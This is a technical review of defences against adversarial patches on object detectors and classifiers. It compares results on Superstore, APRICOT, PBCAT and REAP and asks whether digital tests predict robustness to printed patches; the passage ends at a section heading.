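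The step size also suggests that the attack used patches. It takes 30 steps of 0.067 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Whole-image noise is usually limited to about 0.03 per pixel, so a single step would exceed that limit, whereas 30 steps can take a patch pixel from black to white and back. The baseline was almost certainly patch-trained, but it is unclear whether its training on Superstore used the printed photographs, newly generated digital patches or both.

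Printing is probably not the main reason adversarial training scored poorly, because it also scored below the undefended detector on eight of the ten patches in the INRIA test, where all the patches were pasted into image files. AD-YOLO did better than the undefended detector on the three patches included in training and on two of the new ones, but worse on the other five, including all four from Thys and colleagues.

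A shortage of training data is a plausible cause. Liu and colleagues trained on the whole COCO training set for ten epochs, at about 32 hours per epoch on ten graphics processors, and still thought longer training might have helped. Levi and colleagues trained each competing method on 160 Superstore photographs. KDAT had only 80 pairs, but the frozen copy gives it a detailed target for every image, which may help it keep what the original detector had learned.

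### Ranking the methods on COCO and Superstore

Levi and colleagues tested the same nine methods on COCO with pasted patches, so their scores allow a rough check of whether digital rankings predict printed ones. The nine include the undefended detector and five defences not yet described:

- LGS smooths areas with unusually sharp changes in colour.
- Grad Defense trains the detector to rely only on pixels inside an object's box.
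- SAC, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses a second network to find patches and black them out.
- ObjectSeeker combines the detector's outputs for several partly masked copies of the image.
- PAD masks areas that don't fit in with their surroundings.

In both cases, the mAP scores below are for Faster R-CNN on images attacked with DPatch. The ranks and the correlation are this reference's own calculation.

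| Method | COCO, pasted | Rank | Superstore, printed | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | 0.359 | 1 | 0.493 | 8 | 49 |
| KDAT | 0.344 | 2 | 0.788 | 1 | 1 |
| AD-YOLO | 0.334 | 3 | 0.537 | 7 | 16 |
| SAC | 0.315 | 4 | 0.568 | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| Grad Defense | 0.289 | 5 | 0.542 | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial training | 0.285 | 6 | 0.313 | 9 | 9 |
| ObjectSeeker | 0.279 | 7 | 0.681 | 2 | 25 |
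| LGS | 0.278 | 8 | 0.618 | 3 | 25 |
| Undefended | 0.229 | 9 | 0.568 | 4.5 | 20.25 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and about 0 when they are unrelated. With $d$ for the difference between a method's two ranks and $n$ for the number of methods, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times146.5}{9\times80}\approx-0.2$$

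Digital rank did not predict printed rank among these nine methods, but nine are too few to establish much. A rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.8 to 0.5. PAD alone accounts for a third of the sum, and without it the correlation is about zero. PAD's low rank on Superstore may have little to do with printing, since it reached only 0.649 on the clean photographs. Some of the ranks also depend on small differences, such as the 0.001 between ObjectSeeker and LGS on COCO.

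A bigger problem is that the two columns describe different detectors. The trained methods learned from pasted patches for the COCO test but had photographs of printed patches to learn from for the Superstore test. The images, object classes and amount of training data also changed, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of printing. The Superstore ranks are based on about 20 photographs, and replacing a few of them could reorder most of the middle of the table.

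Levi and colleagues also put the undefended detector at a disadvantage on COCO by keeping only patched images that had fooled it. A different detector could therefore look more robust just by making different mistakes.

Among the patch-trained detectors, the ranking was more consistent than the correlation suggests. KDAT ranked first, AD-YOLO second and adversarial training third in both tests. All three did better than no defence on COCO, but only KDAT did on Superstore.

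### New patches for the defended detector

Levi and colleagues also tested how much harder it is to make a new patch when the attacker has KDAT's weights. For each of 100 COCO images, they optimised a 75×75-pixel patch until it fooled the detector. KDAT raised the average number of optimisation steps from 325 to 351 for Faster R-CNN (8%) and from 384 to 426 for DETR (11%), though the paper gives the range as 8–10%.

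When attacks succeeded, KDAT had added only 26 or 42 steps on average, a delay an attacker would hardly notice. These averages leave out any images on which the defence held.

These patches were digital and image-specific, so KDAT might be more robust to a re-optimised patch on a real product, but the researchers did not print one.

### Learning to recognise patches

AD-YOLO learns to draw a box around the patch as well as around the person or object it is attached to, whereas KDAT trains the detector to ignore the patch. To get varied patches, Ji and colleagues trained the YOLOv2 detector on patches three times in a row and made new patches against each version. This gave them 200 patches, 160 for training and 40 for testing.

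In digital tests with re-optimised patches, average precision for people fell from 88.1% to 33.9% for the undefended detector and from 86.9% to 80.3% for AD-YOLO. The three detectors that Ji and colleagues patch-trained without the extra class scored between 56.4% and 61.7% under the same kind of attack.

Ji and colleagues then printed some of the 40 test patches and had people wear them on their chests in two scenes. In the published pictures, the undefended detector misses the person with the patch, while AD-YOLO finds both the person and the patch. They give only four pictures for each detector and no scores, so the results show that the defence can work on a printed patch, but not how often it does.

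Hofman and colleagues ran a larger test in their shopping-cart study, recording 1,700 videos of expensive products with printed patches going into the cart. Of the attacks that succeeded against the detector under test, AD-YOLO flagged only 10–13%, depending on how closely that detector resembled the one the patches were made for. Its false-alarm rate was zero in three of the four settings and 10% in the fourth. SAC flagged 37–45% of these attacks, but also flagged 32–42% of the harmless videos.

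Hofman and colleagues see this as a general weakness of defences trained on patches, which they expect to do worse on patches that differ from the training examples. Their own defence isn't trained on patches, and its best version flagged 85–92%. However, results from another set of printed patches suggest that unfamiliar patterns can't be the whole explanation.

### APRICOT

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) collected 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches for *APRICOT*. Twenty volunteers took the photographs with their phones in public places, indoors and outdoors. The patches are 10 inches (25 cm) wide and typically fill about 2% of the picture. Each one is meant to make a detector report an object that isn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. The researchers used EOT to optimise the patches over all rotations and a range of sizes against three undefended detectors.

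They first measured how well the patches worked in image files and in print. An attack counts as successful in the table below if the detector draws a box with confidence above 0.30 that overlaps the patch. Each row shows a detector's response to the patches made for it.

| Detector | Target class, pasted | Target class, printed | Any class, pasted | Any class, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
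| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

The printed patches were much less effective, but they were also much smaller in the picture than the pasted ones, which covered 5–25% of the image. Among patches that covered less than 10%, Faster R-CNN reported the attacker's target for 7% of the pasted ones and 15% of the printed ones, so much of the drop from 50% for pasted patches to 17% for printed ones could be due to size. The "any class" rates did fall at similar sizes, from 80% to 41% for Faster R-CNN, but they are less informative about the adversarial pattern because the detectors often reported round patches as doughnuts and square ones as kites.

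Braunegg and colleagues then trained another Faster R-CNN to find the patches. They pasted patches onto the COCO training images at random positions, sizes and angles, and added "patch" to the classes the detector learned. None of its training images contained a printed patch. On the 873 photographs in APRICOT's test set, the detector found 98% of the patches, with an average precision of 0.943.

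This is strong evidence that training on image files can carry over to photographs, at least for finding a patch. The photographs show 54 different patches in everyday surroundings, a far more varied test than Superstore. But a control detector trained on patches of random noise did almost as well, with 98% recall and an average precision of 0.936. The detectors had apparently learned to detect colourful, busy shapes that stand out from the scene, and their most confident false alarms were mostly colourful, textured objects. An attacker could probably evade them by making duller patches, as Braunegg and colleagues acknowledge.

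The noise control also makes AD-YOLO's failure in the shopping cart harder to explain. If a detector trained on random noise can find nearly all of APRICOT's patches, AD-YOLO shouldn't have needed to know the exact patterns on the products. One possible reason is the amount of training data, since COCO has over 100,000 images and Superstore has 1,600 training images. The cart test was also harder because it counted only patches that had already fooled a detector.

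The detector could correctly mark a patch and still falsely report a suitcase in the same place. Braunegg and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened. The benefit of detecting a patch also depends on how the rest of the system uses the detection.

### An adversarially trained detector on APRICOT

Liu and colleagues tested whether patch training makes a detector less likely to report the attacker's target class. They used the 138 photographs of six patches in APRICOT's development set. An attack succeeded if the detector reported the target class with a confidence above 0.30 in a box overlapping the patch. The success rate was 7.97% for an undefended Faster R-CNN and 2.17% with SAC. The adversarially trained detector's rate was slightly higher than the undefended detector's.

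Adversarial training had modestly helped the same detector in digital tests. It raised mAP from 14.4% to 18.6% against re-optimised 100×100-pixel patches on COCO, with similar gains for smaller and larger patches. Clean mAP fell from 49.0% to 40.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the benefit disappeared on APRICOT because its photographs differ too much from the COCO images used in training.

The numbers are too small to confirm that the benefit disappeared. A rate of 7.97% is 11 photographs out of 138, so one or two more would make the rate "slightly higher". The patches had been made for other detectors, and most of them failed even without a defence, which left little room for improvement. The patches used in training were also meant to cause errors of any kind, while APRICOT's patches are meant to make the detector report one particular object, and the score counts only that error.

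Comparing SAC's better result with adversarial training is also unfair, because SAC's patch-finding network had already trained on photographs of printed patches in similar scenes, taken from APRICOT's test set. Liu and colleagues did not retrain the detector itself on these photographs because they considered the dataset too small.

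## Does success in digital tests guarantee success against printed patches?

Most researchers who train models on adversarial patches never print one, and several argue that they don't need to. In an image file, the attacker can set every pixel of the patch to any value. With a physical patch, printing, lighting and the camera lens reduce that control. A model that withstands digital patches should therefore withstand printed ones too.

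This reasoning is sound for the worst possible patch, but no test measures performance against that patch. Papers report how a model did against the patches that someone managed to find, and a good result against those doesn't guarantee anything about printed patches.

### The argument and its premises

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik simulate spectacle frames and stickers in image files and leave aside printing and changes of viewpoint. They consider their digital attacker somewhat stronger than a real one, and call their results a "lower bound" on robustness to physical attacks. Metzen and colleagues call digital patches the "strictly stronger threat model" and conclude that physical attacks will become considerably more difficult against models trained with their method. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) go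 further and call digital validation "sufficient", because attacks typically succeed more often digitally than in print. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, also describe digital attacks as harder to defend against than physical ones.

Wu and Metzen argue from what the two attackers could do, while Li argues from how often attacks have succeeded so far.

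The comparison of what attackers could do is easier to check in symbols. Let $e$ be 1 when the model $f$ gives a wrong answer and 0 when it gives the right one. The worst possible error rates in the file and in print are

$$R_{\text{file}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\delta}\,e(f(A(x,\delta)))\right]\qquad R_{\text{print}}=\max_{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[e(f(C(s,p)))\right]$$

where $A$ pastes the pixel values $\delta$ into the image $x$, and $C$ takes a photograph of the scene $s$ with the printed patch $p$ in it. Suppose that the digital attacker could have produced every one of those photographs by pasting something into a clean photograph of the same scene. Then $R_{\text{print}}\le R_{\text{file}}$, because the digital attacker can always copy whatever the printed patch looks like.

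A test, however, measures $\hat{R}$, the error rate under the patches that the search found, rather than $R_{\text{file}}$. Because $R_{\text{file}}$ is only an upper bound on both $\hat{R}$ and the printed error rate, the printed rate could be higher than $\hat{R}$ even if the digital attacker really is stronger.

To get from a digital result to a printed one, an author needs some of the following premises:

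1. Every photograph of a printed patch lies within the set of changes that the digital test allows.
2. The digital attack comes close to the worst case.
3. The model is as accurate on the new scenes and with the new camera as it is on the test images.
4. If printing weakens attacks on undefended models, it also weakens attacks on defended ones.

Together, premises 1 to 3 make the measured digital error rate an approximate limit on the printed error rate. Li and colleagues' argument rests mainly on premise 4, which can be true when the others are false. But premise 4 is a claim about averages, so it covers only what usually happens.

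### Training on adversarial rectangles

Wu and colleagues wanted to protect a classifier against many kinds of physical attack with one kind of training. Spectacle frames, stickers and patches all cover part of the picture, so the researchers trained the classifier on pictures with an adversarial rectangle that could appear anywhere.

For each training image, the procedure slides a plain grey rectangle over the image and keeps the position that raises the loss most, because optimising a pattern at every position would take far longer. It then fills the rectangle with an adversarial pattern by gradient ascent, in up to 50 steps. A faster version uses the gradient to shortlist 30 positions for faces, or 10 for road signs, and tries the grey rectangle only there. The rectangles cover about 10% of a face image and 5% of a road-sign image.

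The researchers then attacked the classifiers with other shapes. On 40 pictures of stop signs, a sticker attack with 1,000 steps cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 100% to 25%. The best classifier trained on adversarial noise across the whole image kept 42.5%, the best one trained on random noise kept 62.5%, and the best one trained on rectangles kept 90.5%. But rectangle training lowered accuracy on clean road signs of all kinds from 98.7% to 92.5%.

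They also tested universal patches of different sizes. The table shows accuracy for one rectangle-trained classifier on each task.

| Patch area | Faces, undefended | Faces, rectangle-trained | Signs, undefended | Signs, rectangle-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 98.4% | 94.7% |
| 5% | 80.7% | 98.7% | 75.9% | 90.7% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 97.8% | 58.6% | 88.4% |
| 15% | 19.4% | 97.2% | 40.7% | 81.8% |
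| 20% | 9.8% | 81.2% | 33.1% | 72.3% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 24.2% | 22.5% | 58.7% |

In tests that used only digital patches, rectangle training worked very well on faces until the patch was much larger than the training rectangle, and then most of the benefit disappeared. The decline was more gradual on road signs.

### PBCAT

*PBCAT* extends patch training to detectors, and to attacks that cover much more of an object than a patch does. Training on very large patches would be the obvious way to prepare for those attacks, but it can hide the whole object and leave the detector with nothing to learn from. When Li and colleagues doubled the width of their training patches, the detector became less robust to all three attacks they tested. Their solution was to combine small, strong patches with faint noise over the whole image:

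$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+M\odot\delta_p+\delta_g$$

The patch pattern $\delta_p$ can change a pixel by up to 64 brightness levels out of 255, and the noise $\delta_g$ by up to 4. The mask $M$ sets where the patch pattern appears. To build it, the procedure picks a random square inside an object's box and divides it into 64 smaller squares. It then keeps the 32 where the loss has the largest average gradient, since changes there should do the most harm. Each object has a 50% chance of getting a patch, so the detector also trains on objects without one.

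A single pass through the network provides the gradients for the patch, the noise and the weights, which keeps training time manageable. Faster R-CNN took 44 hours to train on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training on faint noise alone.

Li and colleagues re-optimised three attacks against each finished detector. The first was AdvPatch, the person-hiding patch of Thys and colleagues, which Li and colleagues pasted into pedestrian photographs. The second was AdvTexture, from *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a repeating cloth pattern designed so that any piece of the cloth works from any side. The third was AdvCaT, a later attack that makes clothing that looks like ordinary camouflage. The two clothing attacks were tested on rendered images of a 3D person wearing the clothes in front of photographed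 backgrounds. The scores are average precision for people, in per cent.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (undefended) | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Patches alone | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Faint noise alone | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT is clearly the best of the five, but training on patches alone did not help here, even against a patch. This is odd, because Ji and colleagues' patch-trained detectors improved a good deal in a similar test. One possible reason is that the training patches could change a pixel by at most 64 brightness levels, a quarter of the change an AdvPatch pattern makes when it turns a black pixel white.

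Adding square patches to the noise made the detector more robust to AdvPatch but less robust to both kinds of clothing. Most of the gain against clothing came from choosing the small squares by their gradients. The size of that gain is a little uncertain because the paper reports the full method's AdvTexture score as 60.2 in some tables and 63.3 in others without explaining the difference.

The benefit also varied between detectors. Against the same three attacks, PBCAT scored 58.0, 55.1 and 26.0 on the FCOS detector, and 56.3, 16.8 and 56.8 on DN-DETR.

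### Premise 1: photographs that the digital test doesn't cover

Premise 1 is largely true inside the patch. A printer narrows the range of colours, dim light darkens them and a lens blurs the detail, but the result is still a block of pixel values that the digital attacker could have pasted in directly. For a small, flat sticker that faces the camera, printing gives the attacker almost nothing new if the digital test included patches of that size in that position.

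A digital attack changes only the pixels inside the patch, but a real patch also changes pixels outside it. A board held in front of someone's chest casts a shadow on their legs. A large white patch can make the camera shorten its exposure, which darkens everything else. Blur mixes the colours of the patch with those around it. On one of Wu and colleagues' 32×32-pixel road signs, a blur that spreads colours by one pixel in each direction would make a 7×7 sticker affect a 9×9 area, which is 65% more pixels.

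Because of these effects, the guarantee does not strictly hold. They probably matter little in practice, since the attacker has hardly any control over them and models train on many ordinary photographs with shadows and blur.

Universal patches are a less obvious exception. The universal patches of Metzen and colleagues have the same pixel values in every image, but a printed patch's brightness and colour vary between photographs, so no single digital patch matches it in all of them. Their digital attacker is therefore not "strictly stronger" in the mathematical sense unless it can also change the patch's colours from image to image. Again, this is more a gap in the proof than a practical worry, because such variation usually makes the attacker's job harder.

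Patch size is a much bigger problem. In the face-recognition test, accuracy fell from 81% to 24% when the patch grew from 20% to 25% of the image, which would take a sticker only 12% wider. Someone who had tested patches only up to 15% of the image would have reported 97% accuracy and seen no sign of the drop.

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in FNC, a defence that limits how strongly any part of the image can activate a detector's internal features. At the usual patch size, Faster R-CNN had an average precision of at least 53% with FNC and 37% without it. FNC no longer helped against a re-optimised patch with sides 1.5 times as long.

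A digital test also includes only the patch sizes and positions that the researcher allows, even when the attacker can control every pixel of the patch. In Metzen and colleagues' test of traffic-light detectors, the patch covered 0.45% of the image and never overlapped a traffic light. The test therefore did not include a poster photographed from close up or one hanging partly in front of the light.

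### Premise 2: how close the attack came to the worst case

Gradient ascent finds a nearby peak of the loss, which may not be the highest one. Metzen and colleagues therefore attacked their classifiers starting from both random patterns and real images, with seven step sizes and three momentum settings, and sometimes with a filter that removed fine detail. They also ran a search that doesn't use gradients, in case the gradients were misleading.

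The best classifier kept 57% accuracy against the gradient-free search and 53% against the strongest of the other attacks. Since the gradient-free search is a quite different method and did not push accuracy below 53%, that figure is probably close to the classifier's true worst-case accuracy for patches of that size.

The classifier trained with a single evolving patch did far worse when the attack started from a real image than when it started from random noise. A paper that reported only the attacks from random noise would therefore have overstated the model's robustness, even before any patch was printed. The gradient-free search alone would also have understated the weakness, since it left the classifier with 27% accuracy, about three times as much as the strongest attack did.

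Wu and colleagues searched much less thoroughly for universal patches. They designed their face patches on 27 images, with one step size and 100 steps per image. Their 97% accuracy at a patch area of 15% is a good result against those patches, but a stronger search might well have lowered it.

The clothing attacks are probably much weaker than the worst case, too. An AdvTexture pattern has to repeat, and an AdvCaT pattern has to look like camouflage. Zhang, Hu and colleagues dropped both requirements and let the optimiser choose every pixel of a shirt and trousers. This reduced the average precision of a Faster R-CNN trained on faint whole-image noise to 6.0%. Li and colleagues had measured 30.5% with AdvTexture and 39.6% with AdvCaT. Both groups took their noise-trained detector from the same earlier study and rendered people onto the same set of backgrounds, so the freer attack very likely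 explains most of the gap.

Li and colleagues didn't test PBCAT against the freer attack. PBCAT may well resist it better than the noise-trained detector did, but its scores of 60.2% and 56.4% are not safe estimates of its worst case against clothing.

A mathematical proof that no patch can fool the model would make this premise unnecessary. Such proofs exist for some models, but Metzen and colleagues noted in 2021 that the method they knew of worked only for tiny patches and considerably reduced accuracy on clean images.

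### Premise 3: new scenes and a new camera

An error rate under attack includes mistakes that the model would have made without the patch. Suppose that a patch-trained detector finds 95% of people without patches in the digital test and 85% of people with them. With a different camera in a darker street, it might find 80% of people without patches and 75% with them. The printed patch would lower detection by 5 percentage points, half as much as the digital one, but the detector would miss 25% of people wearing patches in the street, compared with 15% in the digital test.

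In a partial check, PBCAT's accuracy did not seem to depend on one source of images. Its training images came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. On clean pedestrian photographs from a different dataset, its average precision was 95.4%, compared with 96.2% for the undefended detector. On rendered images of people in ordinary clothes, it scored 92.5%, compared with 86.4% for the undefended detector.

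Wu and colleagues' road-sign test is weaker evidence about new scenes. Their source dataset has 47 kinds of American traffic sign, and they kept the 16 with the best pictures, partly to avoid extremely blurred ones. This allows a clean comparison between training methods, but it leaves out the kind of picture a camera in a moving car will often take.

Robust training can make a model worse in some conditions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that most defences did better as a person in adversarial clothes moved away from the camera, but the noise-trained detector did not. They think this detector is worse at detecting small objects in general. A digital test with large, nearby people would not reveal this weakness.

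Good accuracy on clean photographs doesn't guarantee success against printed patches either. On Superstore, the supermarket dataset, adversarial training lowered clean mAP by only two points, yet the defended detector scored far below the undefended one on photographs with printed patches.

### Premise 4: from undefended models to defended ones

Li and colleagues state that attacks succeed more often digitally than in print, citing an attack paper by Thys and colleagues and the one that introduced AdvTexture. Both papers tested undefended detectors. Good evidence, including tests by Biton and colleagues and tests on APRICOT, supports the general pattern for such detectors, but a defended detector could behave differently.

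The AdvTexture paper isn't very good evidence on this question, even for undefended detectors. Hu and colleagues pasted single patches onto people for the digital test but made whole garments for the physical one, so the tests differ in much more than printing. The attacks also ranked differently. In the digital test, the original AdvPatch reduced the YOLOv2 detector's average precision to 0.35, while a repeating version reduced it only to 0.83. On real clothes, the repeating version was more effective because some of the pattern still faced the camera when the wearer turned round.

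Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the premise more directly. They optimised four sets of clothes: one against the undefended Faster R-CNN, one against the noise-trained version, one against the version with FNC, and one against all three at once. They scored each set in rendered scenes, then printed the patterns on fabric, had the fabric made into shirts and trousers, and filmed two people turning in circles. They counted an attack as successful in a frame if the detector drew no sufficiently accurate box around the person with confidence above 0.5.

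They evaluated nine defences in this way. None was a patch-trained detector, but the noise-trained one is closely related. Another, Jedi, searches for areas with unusually irregular detail and paints over them before the detector processes the image. The table shows the results most relevant to the premise.

| Detector | Clothes made for | Average precision, rendered | Attack success rate, printed |
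|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended detector | 0.03% | 96.1% |
| Noise-trained | Undefended detector | 62.7% | 5.5% |
| Noise-trained | Noise-trained detector | 6.0% | 76.6% |
| Undefended | Detector with FNC | 1.9% | 78.1% |
| With Jedi | Detector with FNC | 8.0% | 96.9% |

Against the noise-trained detector, the printed clothes do seem to be a weaker attack than the rendered ones, even though the two were measured differently. Clothes made for the undefended detector substantially reduced the noise-trained detector's average precision in the rendered scenes, but hid the wearer in only 5.5% of the real frames. These metrics are not interchangeable, since average precision also counts false alarms and uses boxes at every confidence level.

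Re-optimising the clothes affected the attack's success far more than printing them did. With clothes made for the noise-trained detector, the success rate in print rose from 5.5% to 76.6%. These percentages are consistent with 7 and 98 successes out of 128 frames. Two people can't represent everyone who might wear such clothes, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to chance.

Jedi helped the detector in rendered scenes but made it more vulnerable to printed clothes. Against the clothes made for FNC, it raised the detector's average precision from 1.9% to 8.0% in the rendered scenes, but the printed attack succeeded more often with Jedi than with no defence. Against the clothes made for the noise-trained detector, it raised average precision from 4.4% to 24.2% in the rendered scenes, but it also raised the printed attack success rate from 68.0% to 83.6%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues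 attribute Jedi's good digital results to unrealistic rendering. If they are right, the defence was partly responding to signs that software had drawn the clothes.

A rendered test can also make a defence look worse than it is. With LGS, which smooths areas with sharp changes in colour, the detector had an average precision of only 0.9% against the rendered clothes made for the undefended detector. Against the real clothes, LGS cut the attack success rate from 96.1% to 28.1%.

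These examples come from a larger set of digital and printed results for ten detectors, including the undefended one. Spearman's rank correlation between the digital and printed rankings is about 0.7 for the clothes made for the undefended detector, 0.6 for those made for FNC and 0.4 for those made for three detectors at once. For the clothes made for the noise-trained detector it is about −0.4, but eight of those ten rendered scores lie between 4% and 8%, so their order means little.

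This agreement is better than the −0.2 between pasted patches on COCO and printed ones on Superstore, where the images and the training also differed. Rendered tests seem to give a rough idea of which defences will do well in print, but they are sometimes badly wrong.

### Four videos of adversarial clothing

*PBCAT* includes one test with real objects. The researchers who created AdvTexture and AdvCaT supplied four videos of people wearing the clothes, indoors and outdoors. Li and colleagues report that an undefended Faster R-CNN often failed to detect the wearer in these videos, while the PBCAT-trained detector succeeded in "most frames". They published a demonstration video but no frame counts, so the detection rate could be 60% or 99%.

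The clothing test used fixed patterns that were not designed to fool PBCAT, since both attacks were published at least two years before it, in 2022 and 2023. PBCAT also does well against fixed patches added digitally to images. Two sets of patches made for the undefended detector reduced that detector's average precision to 31.7% and 54.4%, but reduced PBCAT's only to 90.9% and 86.3%.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues later counted the frames for several other defences. They also used videos from the AdvTexture and AdvCaT teams, probably including the same four. For each attack, they took 32 frames from each of six videos, or 192 per attack, showing three people in each of two places. The undefended Faster R-CNN, which the clothes were designed to fool, had an average precision of 0.2% on AdvTexture and 5.9% on AdvCaT. The noise-trained version, which had never been trained on patches, scored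 99.0% and 100%.

The videos are therefore too easy to show what PBCAT's patches add, because the noise-trained detector already scored too high on them for PBCAT to improve on it much. In the re-optimised tests, PBCAT beat the noise-trained detector by 30 points on AdvTexture and 17 on AdvCaT.

PBCAT's near-perfect score is also a poor guide to how it would do against a determined attacker. A noise-trained Faster R-CNN from the same source failed in more than three quarters of frames when Zhang, Hu and colleagues printed clothes designed to fool it. PBCAT might do much better in that test, but Li and colleagues made no clothes designed to fool it.

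## Patches rendered realistically onto photographed road signs

Rendering software can fit a patch to thousands of real photographs, far more than anyone has taken of printed patches. The largest test of this kind uses REAP, a benchmark of 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street photographs. In *REAP* (2022), Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues used the benchmark to test undefended detectors, and in 2023 they added three detectors adversarially trained on patches.

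Patch training cut the attack success rate for Faster R-CNN from 39.2% to 5.1% against a patch 10 inches (25 cm) square, but only from 82.0% to 53.6% against a pair of patches with four times the total area. The patches were re-optimised for each detector, so these results belong in the lower middle cell of the table in the first section.

### Fitting a patch to a sign

The photographs come from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street scenes from around the world in which annotators had outlined the signs. For each sign, software fits an ellipse or polygon to the outline and picks four reference points, such as corners, or three if the sign is triangular. The researchers checked the results and corrected mistakes by hand. Four points are enough to calculate a perspective warp, which turns a square patch into the skewed shape it would have on a sign seen at an angle. Three points allow only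 a simpler warp that keeps parallel edges parallel.

The lighting step multiplies the patch $P$ by a contrast factor and adds a brightness term:

$$P'=\alpha P+\beta$$

The software estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the sign's pixel values. In the final version, $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of those values, and $\alpha$ is the 80th percentile minus the 20th. If these percentiles are 0.2 and 0.5 on a shaded sign, $\alpha$ is 0.3, so black parts of the patch become 0.2, white parts become 0.5, and the patch keeps only 30% of its contrast. An attacker can compute gradients through both steps and so optimise the patch for how it will look on real signs.

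REAP sets patch sizes in inches, but the photographs don't show how big each sign is. It therefore uses an assumed size for every sign of a given type, the American expressway standard. A 10-inch patch covers about 9% of a 36-inch stop sign, but 21% of a 24-inch one, so some patches cover much less or more of the sign than they would in reality.

The benchmark has two versions. REAP-S sorts the signs into 11 classes by shape and size, while the main version, also called REAP, uses the 100 most common types of sign.

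### Checking the rendering against photographs

To choose the rendering method, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs in four scenes with different lighting, each with and without a printed patch, for a total of 44 pairs. They rendered the patch onto each clean photograph and compared the result with the photograph of the real patch.

The perspective warp placed the patch's corners with an average error of 1.13, presumably in pixels, compared with 1.72 for a method that only moved and resized the patch. The best lighting method had an average error of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 28 of 255 brightness levels. The errors may be somewhat larger on new photographs, because the researchers used the same 44 pairs to choose the settings and to measure the errors.

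The comparison covered only corners and pixel values. The researchers did not report whether a detector made the same decisions on the rendered patches as on the printed ones, and similar pixel errors don't guarantee similar decisions. Another lighting method, which matches the average and spread of the sign's brightness, had almost the same pixel error (0.117) as the chosen one. But under attack, the undefended Faster R-CNN's average precision on small diamond-shaped signs was 53.3% with the chosen method and 33.0% with the other.

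*Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) compared an undefended YOLOv3's decisions on printed and digital patches, using a table of household objects. Rotating the patch had similar effects in both, but coloured light did not. Under a coloured lamp, the detector's mAP was 0.40 with the printed patch. It was 0.14 when the researchers digitally recoloured the image to match the lamp as closely as they could, so the simulation greatly overstated how much the patch harmed detection. REAP would probably also miss the effect of coloured light, because it applies the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to red, green and blue.

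### Attack success with and without patch training

Hingun and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, the single-stage detector YOLOF, and DINO, a successor to DETR. For patch training, they made a separate patch for each training sign with five gradient steps of the DPatch attack and placed it at random. They saved the patches after each pass through the data and started the next pass from them.

The tests on REAP-S used one patch per class of sign, made using 1,000 steps and 50 photographs that were then left out of the test. An attack succeeded if the detector found the sign without the patch but missed or mislabelled it with the patch. The table gives the average success rate (%) over the 11 classes before and after patch training. The synthetic signs are drawings of road signs pasted onto street photographs, as in many earlier digital tests.

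| Patch | Signs | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (10×10 inches) | Photographed | 39.2 → 5.1 | 38.9 → 12.7 | 28.0 → 0.1 |
| Small | Synthetic | 73.1 → 43.9 | 88.6 → 73.4 | 56.9 → 22.6 |
| Medium (10×20 inches) | Photographed | 56.1 → 23.5 | 52.8 → 34.7 | 38.4 → 0.1 |
| Medium | Synthetic | 88.3 → 77.3 | 91.1 → 81.7 | 72.6 → 33.9 |
| Large (two of 10×20 inches) | Photographed | 82.0 → 53.6 | 86.1 → 64.3 | 83.5 → 4.3 |
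| Large | Synthetic | 99.6 → 98.8 | 100 → 98.9 | 96.4 → 52.7 |

Patch training helped in every row of the table. The paper concludes that patches fool an undefended detector on less than 28% of signs and a defended one on only 1%, but those figures fit only the small patch on DINO, the most robust of the three detectors.

Success rates also varied widely between signs. For the small patch against the undefended Faster R-CNN, they ranged from 3.8% on upside-down triangles to 89.1% on small diamonds. Patch training reduced the rate on stop signs from 27.7% to 2.0%. After training, the rate was highest on squares, at 15.9%.

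The large patches matter most for comparison with printed attacks because, as Hingun and colleagues note, two well-known attacks on real stop signs used patches of about this size. The adversarially trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOF failed more than half the time against the large patches. These patches cover about 37% of a 36-inch stop sign and nearly all of the smallest rectangular signs, so many of the failures may have occurred simply because the patch hid the sign.

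The paper reports no control test with a plain patch of the same size, so its results don't show how much the pattern matters. Shrestha and colleagues did use control patches in their aerial images, and concluded that any object of similar size would cause much of what researchers commonly report as attack success in that setting.

The defence looked better on the 100-class version. With the large patches, the trained Faster R-CNN missed or mislabelled 13.9% of signs, compared with 59.3% on REAP-S. The attacker had only five photographs per class instead of 50, which probably made the patches weaker. REAP-S also counts some fairly harmless mistakes as errors, such as labelling a large diamond as a small one.

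Patch training didn't clearly reduce accuracy on clean signs. The paper reports a drop of about five points of mAP, but in its own results for the 100-class version, clean mAP was higher with patch training for all three detectors (73.3% versus 72.9% for Faster R-CNN).

### Can synthetic signs predict the results on photographs?

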